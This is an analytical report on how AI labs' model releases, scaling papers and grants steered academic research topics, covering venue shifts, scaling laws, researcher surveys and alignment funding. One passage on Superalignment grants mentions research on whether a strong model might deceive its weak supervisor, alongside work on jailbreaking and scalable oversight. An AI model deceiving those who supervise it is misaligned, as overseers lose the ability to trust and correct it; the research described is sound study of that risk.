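Sending a paper to a different conference is not the same as changing its subject, so Jurgens split the movement into two parts. "Composition" is the part that comes from researchers working on different topics. "Convention" is the part that comes from sending papers on the same topic to different venues. For each venue, one adds up the following over all topics:

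change in venue's share = (change in topic's weight × venue's average share of the topic) + (topic's average weight × change in venue's share of the topic)

A topic's weight is its share of the researchers' papers, and each average is the mean of the values for the earlier and later periods. The first term measures composition and the second measures convention.

Suppose 20% of a group's papers are about language models, and machine learning conferences publish half of those and none of the group's other work. The conferences' share of the group's papers is then 10%. If language model papers grow to 60% of the group's work and nothing else changes, that share rises to 30%, entirely through composition. If they stay at 20% but the group publishes all of them at machine learning conferences, the share rises to 20%, entirely through convention.

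Jurgens did the calculation twice, with broad subfields from a publication database and with 50 narrower topics that software found by grouping similar papers. The results, in percentage points, differ a good deal:

| Topics used | Venues | Total change | Composition | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subfields | Language | −1.4 | −3.4 | +2.0 |
| Broad subfields | General machine learning | +8.0 | +3.3 | +4.7 |
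| 50 narrow topics | Language | −8.3 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| 50 narrow topics | General machine learning | +11.9 | +6.1 | +5.8 |

(These totals are smaller than the fall from 80% to 63% partly because they compare two six-year periods and give more weight to people who publish a lot.)

Jurgens concludes that the movement comes more from convention than from changed topics. With broad subfields, this is true of the gain at machine learning venues, where convention accounts for 58% of the gain. With narrow topics, convention accounts for slightly less than half. The decline at language venues comes from changed topics with either grouping.

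Narrow topics are a better guide than broad subfields to what people chose to study. About 74% of the papers fall into a single broad subfield, "Artificial Intelligence", so a researcher could switch from translation to testing chatbots without leaving it. By the narrow-topic measure, researchers who moved away from language venues had also moved further from their earlier subjects than those who stayed. Among the ten largest topics with a strong presence at language venues, only two declined there, both about large language models, while work on translation and summarization stayed.

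Established researchers changed subject, so newcomers cannot account for the whole shift, but they were moving in the same direction. Jurgens also looked at where people published their first three papers as lead author on a language topic. Among those who started in 2019, 84% published mostly at language venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share publishing mostly at general machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%.

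Citations may be part of the attraction of machine learning conferences. Jurgens matched each machine learning conference paper with the three most similar papers from language venues in the same year, and estimated that it received 75% more citations. Among papers by the same author, the gap was 118%. The same-author comparison addresses the possibility that more famous people publish at NeurIPS, but authors may also send their best work there and their weaker papers to ACL, which would produce a gap even if the venue made no difference. Jurgens suggests that the gap could help explain the migration, but doesn't claim that publishing at these venues causes the extra citations.

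### Finding fault with the models became a subject

Many academics responded to the new models by studying their limitations. Kostikova and colleagues gathered almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, some from the leading language conferences and ICLR and the rest from preprints. They used a language model to rate how much each relevant abstract discussed the limitations of language models. Its ratings matched those of human raters about as closely as the human ratings matched one another. By these ratings, 14,648 papers discussed such limitations in some depth.

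In early 2022 about 10% of papers on language models were of this kind. By 2025 about a third were. Since more than 75% of the conference papers concerned language models by late 2024, research on the models' limitations must have made up roughly a quarter of everything at those conferences. ("Concerned" is generous here, because the survey includes papers that only mention a language model in the abstract.)

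Common subjects included reasoning errors, social bias, security and "hallucination", in which a model states falsehoods as fact. Papers on these subjects are often bad publicity for the labs, but they still count as a change of topic in response to what labs release. If an academic spends a year documenting GPT-4's mistakes, OpenAI's release schedule has shaped her work, even if she doesn't believe what OpenAI says about the model.

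Among preprints about limitations, the share on security and on alignment (getting a model to follow human intentions and values) rose, while the share on bias and fairness fell from a peak of nearly 25% to about 13%. There were still far more papers on bias and fairness than when their share peaked, because research on limitations had grown many times over.

Kostikova and colleagues see a break in the second quarter of 2023. Before then, each topic's share fluctuated from quarter to quarter, and afterwards most shares stabilized or changed steadily. They link this to the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other major models in the months before and after.

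Topic shares became steadier around the time of the large language model releases, but this could be an effect of sample size. Most topics had fewer than 25 conference papers and fewer than 100 preprints before the break, which the researchers say makes the early figures harder to interpret. If only 60 papers appear in a quarter, a topic with a true share of 20% can easily come out between 10% and 30%. With 1,000 papers, the range shrinks to about 17% to 23%. The shares would therefore have become steadier even if nobody's priorities had changed. The growth in the number of these papers is better evidence of a change in 2023.

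Some of the recent growth in papers on "reasoning" must come from authors putting a new label on existing work. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, "reasoning" first appears as a key phrase in 2024, with 47 papers, and jumps to 216 in 2025, which they treat as the strongest sign of a coming boom. But the survey found that errors in reasoning were already among the most studied limitations in 2022.

### What the 2026 data add

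The 2026 figures mostly cover ICLR, which met in April. The conference accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions, up from 3,704 of 11,603 in 2025 (ICLR, *2026 Fact Sheet*, 2026).

PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a personal blog post, finds signs of work on language models or other large general-purpose models in 2,260 of 5,410 posters, or 41.8%. Kostikova and colleagues counted 30% for ICLR 2024, but they used different rules, so the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. Of the 2,260 posters, 44.5% involved evaluation or benchmarks, and 10% dealt directly with safety, jailbreaking or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The categories overlap, and the blog does not explain how it assigned posters to them.

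Authors' own keywords allow a cleaner comparison, but only for one spelling of the term. "Large Language Models" appeared on 488 of 11,672 submissions in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* and on 1,053 of 19,809 in its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. The count more than doubled, while the share rose from 4.2% to 5.3%.

Other authors in 2026 wrote "LLM" (726 submissions), "Large Language Model" (459), "large language models" (382) or "LLMs" (329). If no submission used more than one of the five spellings, together they would cover about 15% of submissions, almost three times the share of the most common one.

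## What did the scaling papers tell academics, and why did some change course?

The scaling papers forecast that a language model's error would keep falling predictably as developers made the model bigger and trained it on more text with more computing power. This was unwelcome news for universities, which had little computing power. But the researchers who describe changing course mostly credit the models they tried, such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT, rather than the papers.

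### A formula for error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers of many sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team worked at OpenAI, though Kaplan also had a post at Johns Hopkins University.

The researchers scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not been trained on. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in advance. A lower loss means better predictions.

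When the models had plenty of data and trained for long enough, their loss depended on their size in a simple way:

L(N) = (Nc ÷ N)^α

- L(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- Nc is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. It depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning.
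- α is about 0.076 and sets how quickly the loss falls as the model grows.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, Nc ÷ N is 88,000, so the loss is 88,000^0.076, or about 2.38. For one with 10 billion, it is about 1.99, which is 16% lower. Any tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by the same 16%, because 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. In this example, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 9% to 14%.

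These gains are steady, but halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The paper's similar formula for computing power has an exponent of 0.050, which implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

Kaplan and his co-authors found that a model's design mattered much less than its size. When they kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the model's shape, the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. This discouraged academics who designed new architectures, perhaps more than it should have. By the paper's own formula, cutting the loss by 3% through size alone takes 50% more parameters.

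### GPT-3 and DeepMind's correction

The 2020 paper also advised developers with a larger computing budget to put most of it into a bigger model and only a little into more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor, and trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Researchers were most surprised that it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The scaling formula had not predicted this, because it forecasts a model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss.

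In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a correction, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. The two recommendations differ a good deal for someone with ten times the computing power:

| Recommendation | Increase in model size | Increase in training data |
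|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla. It had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but was trained on more than four times as much text. The two took about the same amount of computing to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

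The labs had spent two years building models that were too big for their data, partly because they followed the advice in a lab's paper. Academics who accepted that advice would have overestimated how large a useful model had to be.

Academics later helped explain the error. In 2024, Porian and colleagues, led from Tel Aviv University, reproduced the 2020 result with models of under a billion parameters. They traced the disagreement with DeepMind to three technical choices, including how the 2020 team counted the computation in a model's last layer. After they corrected for these, their result was close to DeepMind's.

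### What a university group could do

A rough calculation shows how far behind a university group was. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, according to the 2020 paper. Suppose a group had eight Nvidia A100s, the leading AI chips of 2020, which together performed 10^15 operations a second.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training time for the group |
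|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 10 years |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 16 years |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 19 years |
| The group's own model, by Chinchilla's rule | 4.6 billion | 93 billion | 20 | 1 month |

A model with 70 billion parameters, like Chinchilla, takes much less memory to run and adapt than one with 175 billion. This would have helped such a group if DeepMind had released Chinchilla, but it did not. The smaller size also did not help the group train a frontier model.

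The group could still look for better methods. By the formula for computing power, a method that cut loss by 5% would help as much as multiplying the computing budget by 2.8. But the group would struggle to prove a method's value, because one that works on small models may stop working on large ones, and the group cannot afford to test it on those.

The imaginary group could also study scaling itself with small models, as Porian and colleagues did. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), a more recent example from outside both universities and labs, combined publicly known training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, which would take the group less than three hours. Patel and Han found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models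 had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their test was too small to show whether this also holds for frontier models. If it does, that would be good news for academics, who can work on datasets without a huge computer.

With GPT-3, academics could also stop training their own models and study OpenAI's by prompting it. This was cheap and needed little engineering, but researchers had to pay for access and could not look inside the model. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the barrier to entry had become both lower and higher, because researchers could learn plenty by prodding the models but needed a lot of computing power to study their internal workings.

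### What language researchers thought of scale

Most researchers in natural language processing (NLP) did not accept the strongest claims about scale, but they thought many of their colleagues did. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* reports a survey from May and June 2022, soon after the Chinchilla paper and six months before ChatGPT. Its 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

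In the survey, only 17% of respondents agreed that bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between what researchers believed and what they thought others believed. Most respondents (72%) also said the field focused too much on scaling up, compared with a predicted 58%.

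These mistaken beliefs could affect what people study. The survey paper warns that a young researcher may avoid a subject she considers important if she thinks others don't value it and reviewers will reject it. So loud public enthusiasm for scale could change what academics work on even if it convinced few of them.

The survey had no question about where people got their impressions, so it cannot show that the labs caused the mistake. The mix of respondents may also explain some of the gap. The largest group, 37%, had heard about the survey on Twitter, where the arguments about scale were especially loud. And 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

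People who thought the field was too focused on scale also tended to think that companies had too much influence (a moderate correlation of 0.43). Among academics, 82% thought companies had too much influence, as did 58% of company researchers, a surprisingly high share for people describing their own employers.

Gururaja and colleagues held their 26 interviews between November 2022 and May 2023, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that period. Some interviewees described scaling as a reliable recipe that took resources but little thought, so they gave it low status. A minority disagreed, saying that the latest large models had abilities nobody had expected and that outsiders underestimated the engineering needed to train them.

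Interviewees also said that once a new method stops producing easy papers, researchers start looking for its flaws, such as bias or wasted computing power, or try to work out why it succeeds. One mid-career researcher preferred this kind of work and was happy to leave "pushing numbers" to graduate students. If this cycle is as regular as the interviewees believed, much of the later work on the weaknesses of language models would have followed their success no matter who had announced it.

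Many researchers worried about unequal computing power. One feared that the field was creating "an upper class of AI", with everyone else building on models they could not reproduce. Another pointed out that reviewers used to excuse academics from matching Google's results, because Google had the whole internet to work with, but that reviewers no longer made this allowance. Others expected clever people to find more efficient methods. Even staff at large technology companies said they were short of computing power.

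Every interviewee had at least three relevant publications, so the study missed students who gave up before reaching that point. One interviewee did describe colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

### Why some changed course

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. None of them mentions the 2020 scaling paper. In most of these accounts, using a model changed the researcher's mind.

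Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer had much less effect at first. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, said it passed him by. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a research team that discussed Transformers that summer and decided they were a fad.

When Google released BERT as a free model the next year, researchers abandoned many of their projects, according to Julian Michael, then a doctoral student. Anna Rogers, then a postdoc, remembers her group deciding to work on BERT because it was "what's trending", and she accepted this as what the field was doing. She was fairly clearly following her colleagues rather than the evidence, though they were presumably reacting to BERT's results.

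Some academics saw what GPT-3 could do by testing it themselves. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Potts tried to show his group that GPT-3 would fail at logic questions, but had to admit that it was "much more than a party trick".

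McCoy said that ChatGPT then made whole areas of research redundant, as a rival's paper normally does to a single project. EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference, met about a week after ChatGPT's release, and attendees asked one another what was left to work on. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, said that students who had already started their dissertations "really had to pivot hard". He knew of nobody who quit, though some became cynical and slowed down. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas had a student who considered leaving because the most important work seemed to be happening in industry.

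Early-career mathematicians may be going through something similar, although we can't tell from Brandenberger and colleagues' survey of their career prospects how many have changed subject.

Sam Bowman's account suggests that academics could have learned about scaling without OpenAI's paper. As a professor at New York University, he checked results that people submitted to a public leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of the improvement came from simple or old ideas at a larger scale, and became interested in what would happen if this continued. He later moved to Anthropic.

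Public argument directly caused at least one well-known paper. Emily Bender of the University of Washington had grown tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand language, so she and Alexander Koller wrote an academic version of her case. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate human messages without knowing anything about life on land. Not all the claims she was answering came from labs, but of these accounts, this one comes closest to a change caused by talk alone.

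These recollections are good evidence that the releases disrupted people's work, but weaker evidence of why. Quanta chose and edited the interviews, and by the time they spoke, the interviewees knew how successful language models had become. Rogers is frank about following her group, but more researchers may have done the same than say so.

### Advice to work on something else

Some lab messaging discouraged academics from working on language models. In 2024, Meta's Yann LeCun told students to avoid them, arguing that large companies were already handling this work and that students had little to add. He wanted students to work on systems that would overcome the models' limitations, which was the kind of research he was doing himself.

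There is little sign that many students followed his advice. The share of conference papers on language models kept rising after his remarks. It might have risen faster without them, but free models, eager reviewers and many jobs gave students reasons to work on language models despite a famous scientist's advice.

In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024), Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues gave more encouraging advice to researchers shaken by ChatGPT. They compared the situation to 2005, when very large n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short phrases, arrived in machine translation. They argued from that history that differences in scale do not last and that researchers can help reduce them. They also argued that many applications need better data more than better hardware. DeepMind's correction of the 2020 paper fits the point about data, since it showed that even a lab with plenty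 of hardware had been using too little data.

Some academics turned to criticism. Bender wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, after Timnit Gebru, then at Google, asked her whether one existed. Gebru had watched colleagues argue that Google needed a bigger model because OpenAI had one. The critics rejected the labs' enthusiasm, but they chose their subject because of the race between labs.

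Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, spent much of 2024 on the fundamental limits of language models. She had found that the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but did badly with three- and four-digit numbers. Some people reacted as if she had "hurt their baby", and she worried about becoming known only for saying what models could not do. By 2025 she was thinking about other problems.

Others objected to the terms on which the labs let them do research. Rogers considered making a benchmark for GPT-3 but dropped the idea because she saw it as testing a company's product for free. McCoy thinks researchers who study what AI systems can do should use models whose training data they can see, but says most do not. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit better equipped than most universities, began building such a model after ChatGPT showed how far ahead OpenAI was. It released the model,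 OLMo, in 2024.

Michael argued against the critics. He wrote a long rebuttal of the octopus paper and later became an AI alignment researcher.

### OpenAI's loss curve as research material

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a blog post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that prompted a burst of outside research within days (Pachocki, 2026). The post gives figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the stage before they learn to act as assistants. Its measure, log-perplexity, is another name for the loss in the 2020 formula. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards.

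On the day OpenAI posted the figures, Raschka (2026) used them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. He had already been arguing for a year that pretraining was still improving, so the data gave him better evidence but didn't change his subject.

Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a reanalysis titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that OpenAI's best model typically gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

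The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggested a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and need not continue. gw did not claim to be certain, but thought METR should have considered this explanation first.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The blogger doubted this but noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of text. That text came from OpenAI's own code. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so they could improve on this test without getting much better at predicting other text.

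By 30 November an outside researcher, Ivanov, had tested the safety proposal to cap how well base models predict text. Such a cap would slow AI less if companies could keep improving their models in later training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 downloadable models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on a general index of ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, if closed models behave in the same way, which Ivanov says is far from certain. His result changed little whether he measured prediction on code, web pages or other text.

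His study gives some support to Saphra and colleagues' optimism about scale, because no outsider could have run such a range of large models in 2020. Still, he had to leave out one model because it did not fit on his machine, and training any of the largest would have cost far more than running it.

On 4 December Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling paper and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it to set limits.

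OpenAI's post caused some of this work, since nobody outside the company could have analysed its figures before it published them. But most of the people who responded quickly work outside universities, and many of them already studied the pace of AI progress. The post also contained new data, not just messaging.

OpenAI published a chart with dates on one axis, and Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute instead. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent improvement came from more training compute and how much from better methods.

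## Does money or model access from labs steer academic subjects?

Money from labs probably steers academics, but mostly towards subjects close to what they already study. The best measurement comes from biomedicine, where it took about four times the money to get a scientist to change subject slightly. Model access may matter more in AI because it determines which experiments an academic can run, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

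### How a call for proposals steers

A funder's call for proposals can influence many more researchers than its grants do, because applicants plan research to fit the funder's subjects and only a few are funded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project and funded 60. Some of the more than 700 unfunded teams may have gone ahead with their alignment research anyway, and others presumably returned to their old subjects. A count of funded papers would miss the call's influence on these teams.

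A funder that accepts about one application in 13 also has a lot of control over which version of a subject goes ahead. Applicants have more reason to guess what the funder wants when fewer applications succeed. By comparison, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, accepted 19% of applications between May 2023 and March 2024.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

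In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In December the team published a paper on weak-to-strong generalization, a setup where researchers train a large model on a smaller model's imperfect answers. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the large one for a future system that people cannot fully check.

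Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 70% after training on the small model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap. In OpenAI's experiments, the large models consistently did better than the small models whose answers they were trained on.

OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, came with free code and a $10 million grant programme to "kickstart" more research. As with BERT, it is hard to tell which part drew academics in. According to a note on the talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023), OpenAI had also planned more than $2 million in prizes but moved that money into the grants. Unlike prizes, which reward whoever succeeds, grants let the funder choose who starts the work.

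The call, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered between $100,000 and $2 million to university groups, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Besides weak-to-strong generalization, the call listed interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight (using AI to help people check other AI systems' work) and other topics, including honesty and robustness. The list was broad enough that many machine learning researchers could have qualified without changing their subject much.

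OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring in people who had never worked on alignment. It advised applicants to explain why their work mattered for "AGI alignment", meaning the alignment of AI as capable as people. Winners only had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI also promised them a shared chat group and office hours with its researchers. So most of the steering would have happened while people were writing their applications, with perhaps a little more through the chat group and office hours.

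The $10 million could pay for at most 100 awards of $100,000 or more. There seems to be no complete public list of the winners, so the acknowledgements in their papers are the best record. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) thanks OpenAI for one of the grants, along with the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and a US defence fellowship. Its three authors had already written together in 2022 about learning from weak labels. OpenAI's paper and money may have led them to work on alignment, but they did not have to learn a new field to do so.

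OpenAI ran the programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who provided part of the $10 million. A commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said that at least half the money came from his philanthropy. If so, OpenAI chose the subjects for $10 million of research but paid for at most half of it.

### After the team closed

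OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, five months after the call. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI's leaders now put more weight on testing the models they were building than on theories about controlling future ones.

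Most of the computing power promised in the 20% pledge never arrived, so the pledge was essentially just messaging. Academics who took it as a sign that the subject would have a rich sponsor for years were wrong, though they could not have known that in 2023.

Outside research on the team's subjects carried on without it, and often without OpenAI's money:

- *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which came out in June 2024, asks whether a strong model might deceive its weak teacher. Its authors thank China's national science foundation and a Beijing city programme.
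- *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) took its name from the subject OpenAI had promoted, but acknowledges support from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia.
- *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, still treats weak-to-strong generalization as a live subject and credits OpenAI with introducing it. Theorists have since tried to relate how much a strong student improves on its weak teacher to how much the two disagree.
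- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is about scalable oversight. Its authors thank Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for support.

These papers are good evidence that a lab can get researchers to take up a subject without paying all of them, but weaker evidence that the grants made no difference. Most of the work on the June 2024 paper probably took place before the team closed, and one-year grants from the programme would have lasted into 2025. A yearly count of papers on weak-to-strong generalization, split by funder, would be more informative than four examples.

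Open Philanthropy paid academics for this sort of work before OpenAI did. In 2021 it invited proposals on aligning deep learning systems, and it later recommended $15.7 million in grants. It grouped the recipients, many of them university professors, under headings such as interpretability and techniques for improving human feedback. Some of the people who worked on these subjects after December 2023 would surely have done so without OpenAI's call.

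### Company, philanthropic and public money

Most of the other large programmes also mix their money, so it helps to ask separately who pays and who chooses.

| Programme | Who pays | Size | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2021 call | Philanthropy | $15.7 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | US government, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy | $20 million | NSF |
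| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund, from 2023 | Four companies and several philanthropic donors | Over $10 million | An independent manager, then the companies' own association |
| Alignment Project, first round | Governments, companies and philanthropy | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute |

The NSF programme is funded by public money with a philanthropic share, and opened months before OpenAI's call. It funded research into ways to give strong assurances that systems that learn from data will behave safely. Academics with these grants were working on AI safety without a lab's involvement.

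The AI Safety Fund is closer to the labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, together with donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a 2025 update from the companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Only four are universities. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, but none of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content, which suggests that asking for work on a subject doesn't guarantee it gets funded.

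An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until the institute began to close down in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum then took over and said the remaining money would go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. This gives the companies more direct control, though a small remaining budget could also explain the narrower scope.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. In OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says that its money does not influence how the institute selects projects and only pays for more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. The order of events supports this. Applicants had written their proposals before OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, so its money can hardly have shaped them. (Later applicants will know that OpenAI is a backer.)

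Mixed funding makes it hard to trace a paper's subject to a funder. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) thanks more than a dozen sources of support, including the NSF, two US military research agencies, Open Philanthropy, Amazon and a Google programme that lends out computing power. A study that counts any paper thanking a company as company-funded would include this one.

It is also unclear whether public grants followed the labs' subjects, because no study seems to have compared NSF or European awards on language models before and after ChatGPT. Both funders publish their awards, so somebody could count them. But academics had written many of the proposals funded in early 2023 before ChatGPT came out, which is also a problem with conference papers from that period. Unsuccessful proposals are not public, so a rise in awards could mean either that academics proposed more work on language models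 or that reviewers came to prefer it.

It is also hard to tell whether money leads or follows a subject's popularity. One could compare grants and papers on each subject year by year, but the result depends on how one classifies the grants. If a database recorded Open Philanthropy's $15.7 million only as "technical safety", interpretability would seem to have received none of it. Grant records also leave out what labs pay their own interpretability researchers. Both problems could make a subject look badly underfunded when it is not.

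### How far does money move scientists?

The most careful estimate comes from medical research. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requests for applications, which set money aside for particular subjects. He looked at which scientists applied and how close each request was to their earlier work. Applications have an advantage over publications because they include scientists who tried to change direction and failed.

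Myers measured closeness by the topics that two documents share, giving rare topics more weight:

similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

A topic's weight in a document rises with how often it appears there and falls with the square root of how common it is overall. If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, its weight in each document is 10 times larger, so sharing it adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers on Zika are therefore scored as much closer than two papers that both mention cells.

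He then estimated that it would take about four times the funding to make up for a fit one standard deviation worse. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the increase at $1 million a year, implying a starting point of roughly $330,000.

One standard deviation is a small difference. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, while testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about average in closeness. Myers estimates that the scientist would want four times the money to choose the HIV-related project over the dengue one.

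Researchers' fit with a grant affected whether they applied much more than the grant's size did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity increased the chance of applying by roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

These figures probably overstate the cost of getting an AI researcher to change subjects. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas someone who studies language models can switch from translation to interpretability on the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps, so the subjects may be less popular with scientists than average. Labs tend to promote subjects that are already becoming popular, and researchers should need less money to take those up. OpenAI's fellowships were meant to attract students, who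 have less expertise to abandon than the established scientists who usually win NIH grants.

The length of a grant matters too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without job security. Longer and larger grants both reduced the emphasis on speed. A one-year student fellowship is short and goes to someone without job security, so it may well change what the student studies, but it probably won't lead to a slow or risky project.

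### Changing people or choosing them

A company can change what a field studies without getting any researcher to switch subjects, by funding people who already work on a particular topic. Suppose 50 researchers study how people use a product, 50 study its design, and each writes one paper a year. If the company funds 20 people in the first group and the money lets each of them write two papers a year, that group's share of the literature rises from 50% to 58%.

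*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found a pattern that would fit this story. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules. Papers about people sharing misinformation had more of these ties than average, and papers about platform dynamics had few. Papers on the other three subjects, mental health, social networks and political behaviour, were close to average.

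The 49% figure covers more than funding, since writing a paper with a company employee also counted. But the researchers could find only ties that appear in public records. When they checked journal editors' CVs, they found that the public records showed just 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Companies seem to have favoured a small group of researchers rather than tried to influence the whole field. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any company tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company ties changed scientists' priorities or companies chose scientists who already shared theirs. Access may also steer research, because some studies of user behaviour need a platform's data or its permission to experiment.

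In 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla made a similar argument about AI ethics. They looked at faculty working on the subject at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and estimated that 58% had received money from Big Tech, according to *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). Abdalla and Abdalla argued that companies can steer researchers without intending to, if those who award the money and those who apply have different ideas of what ethics is. They thought this favoured technical work, such as mathematical definitions of fairness, over asking whether a system should exist.

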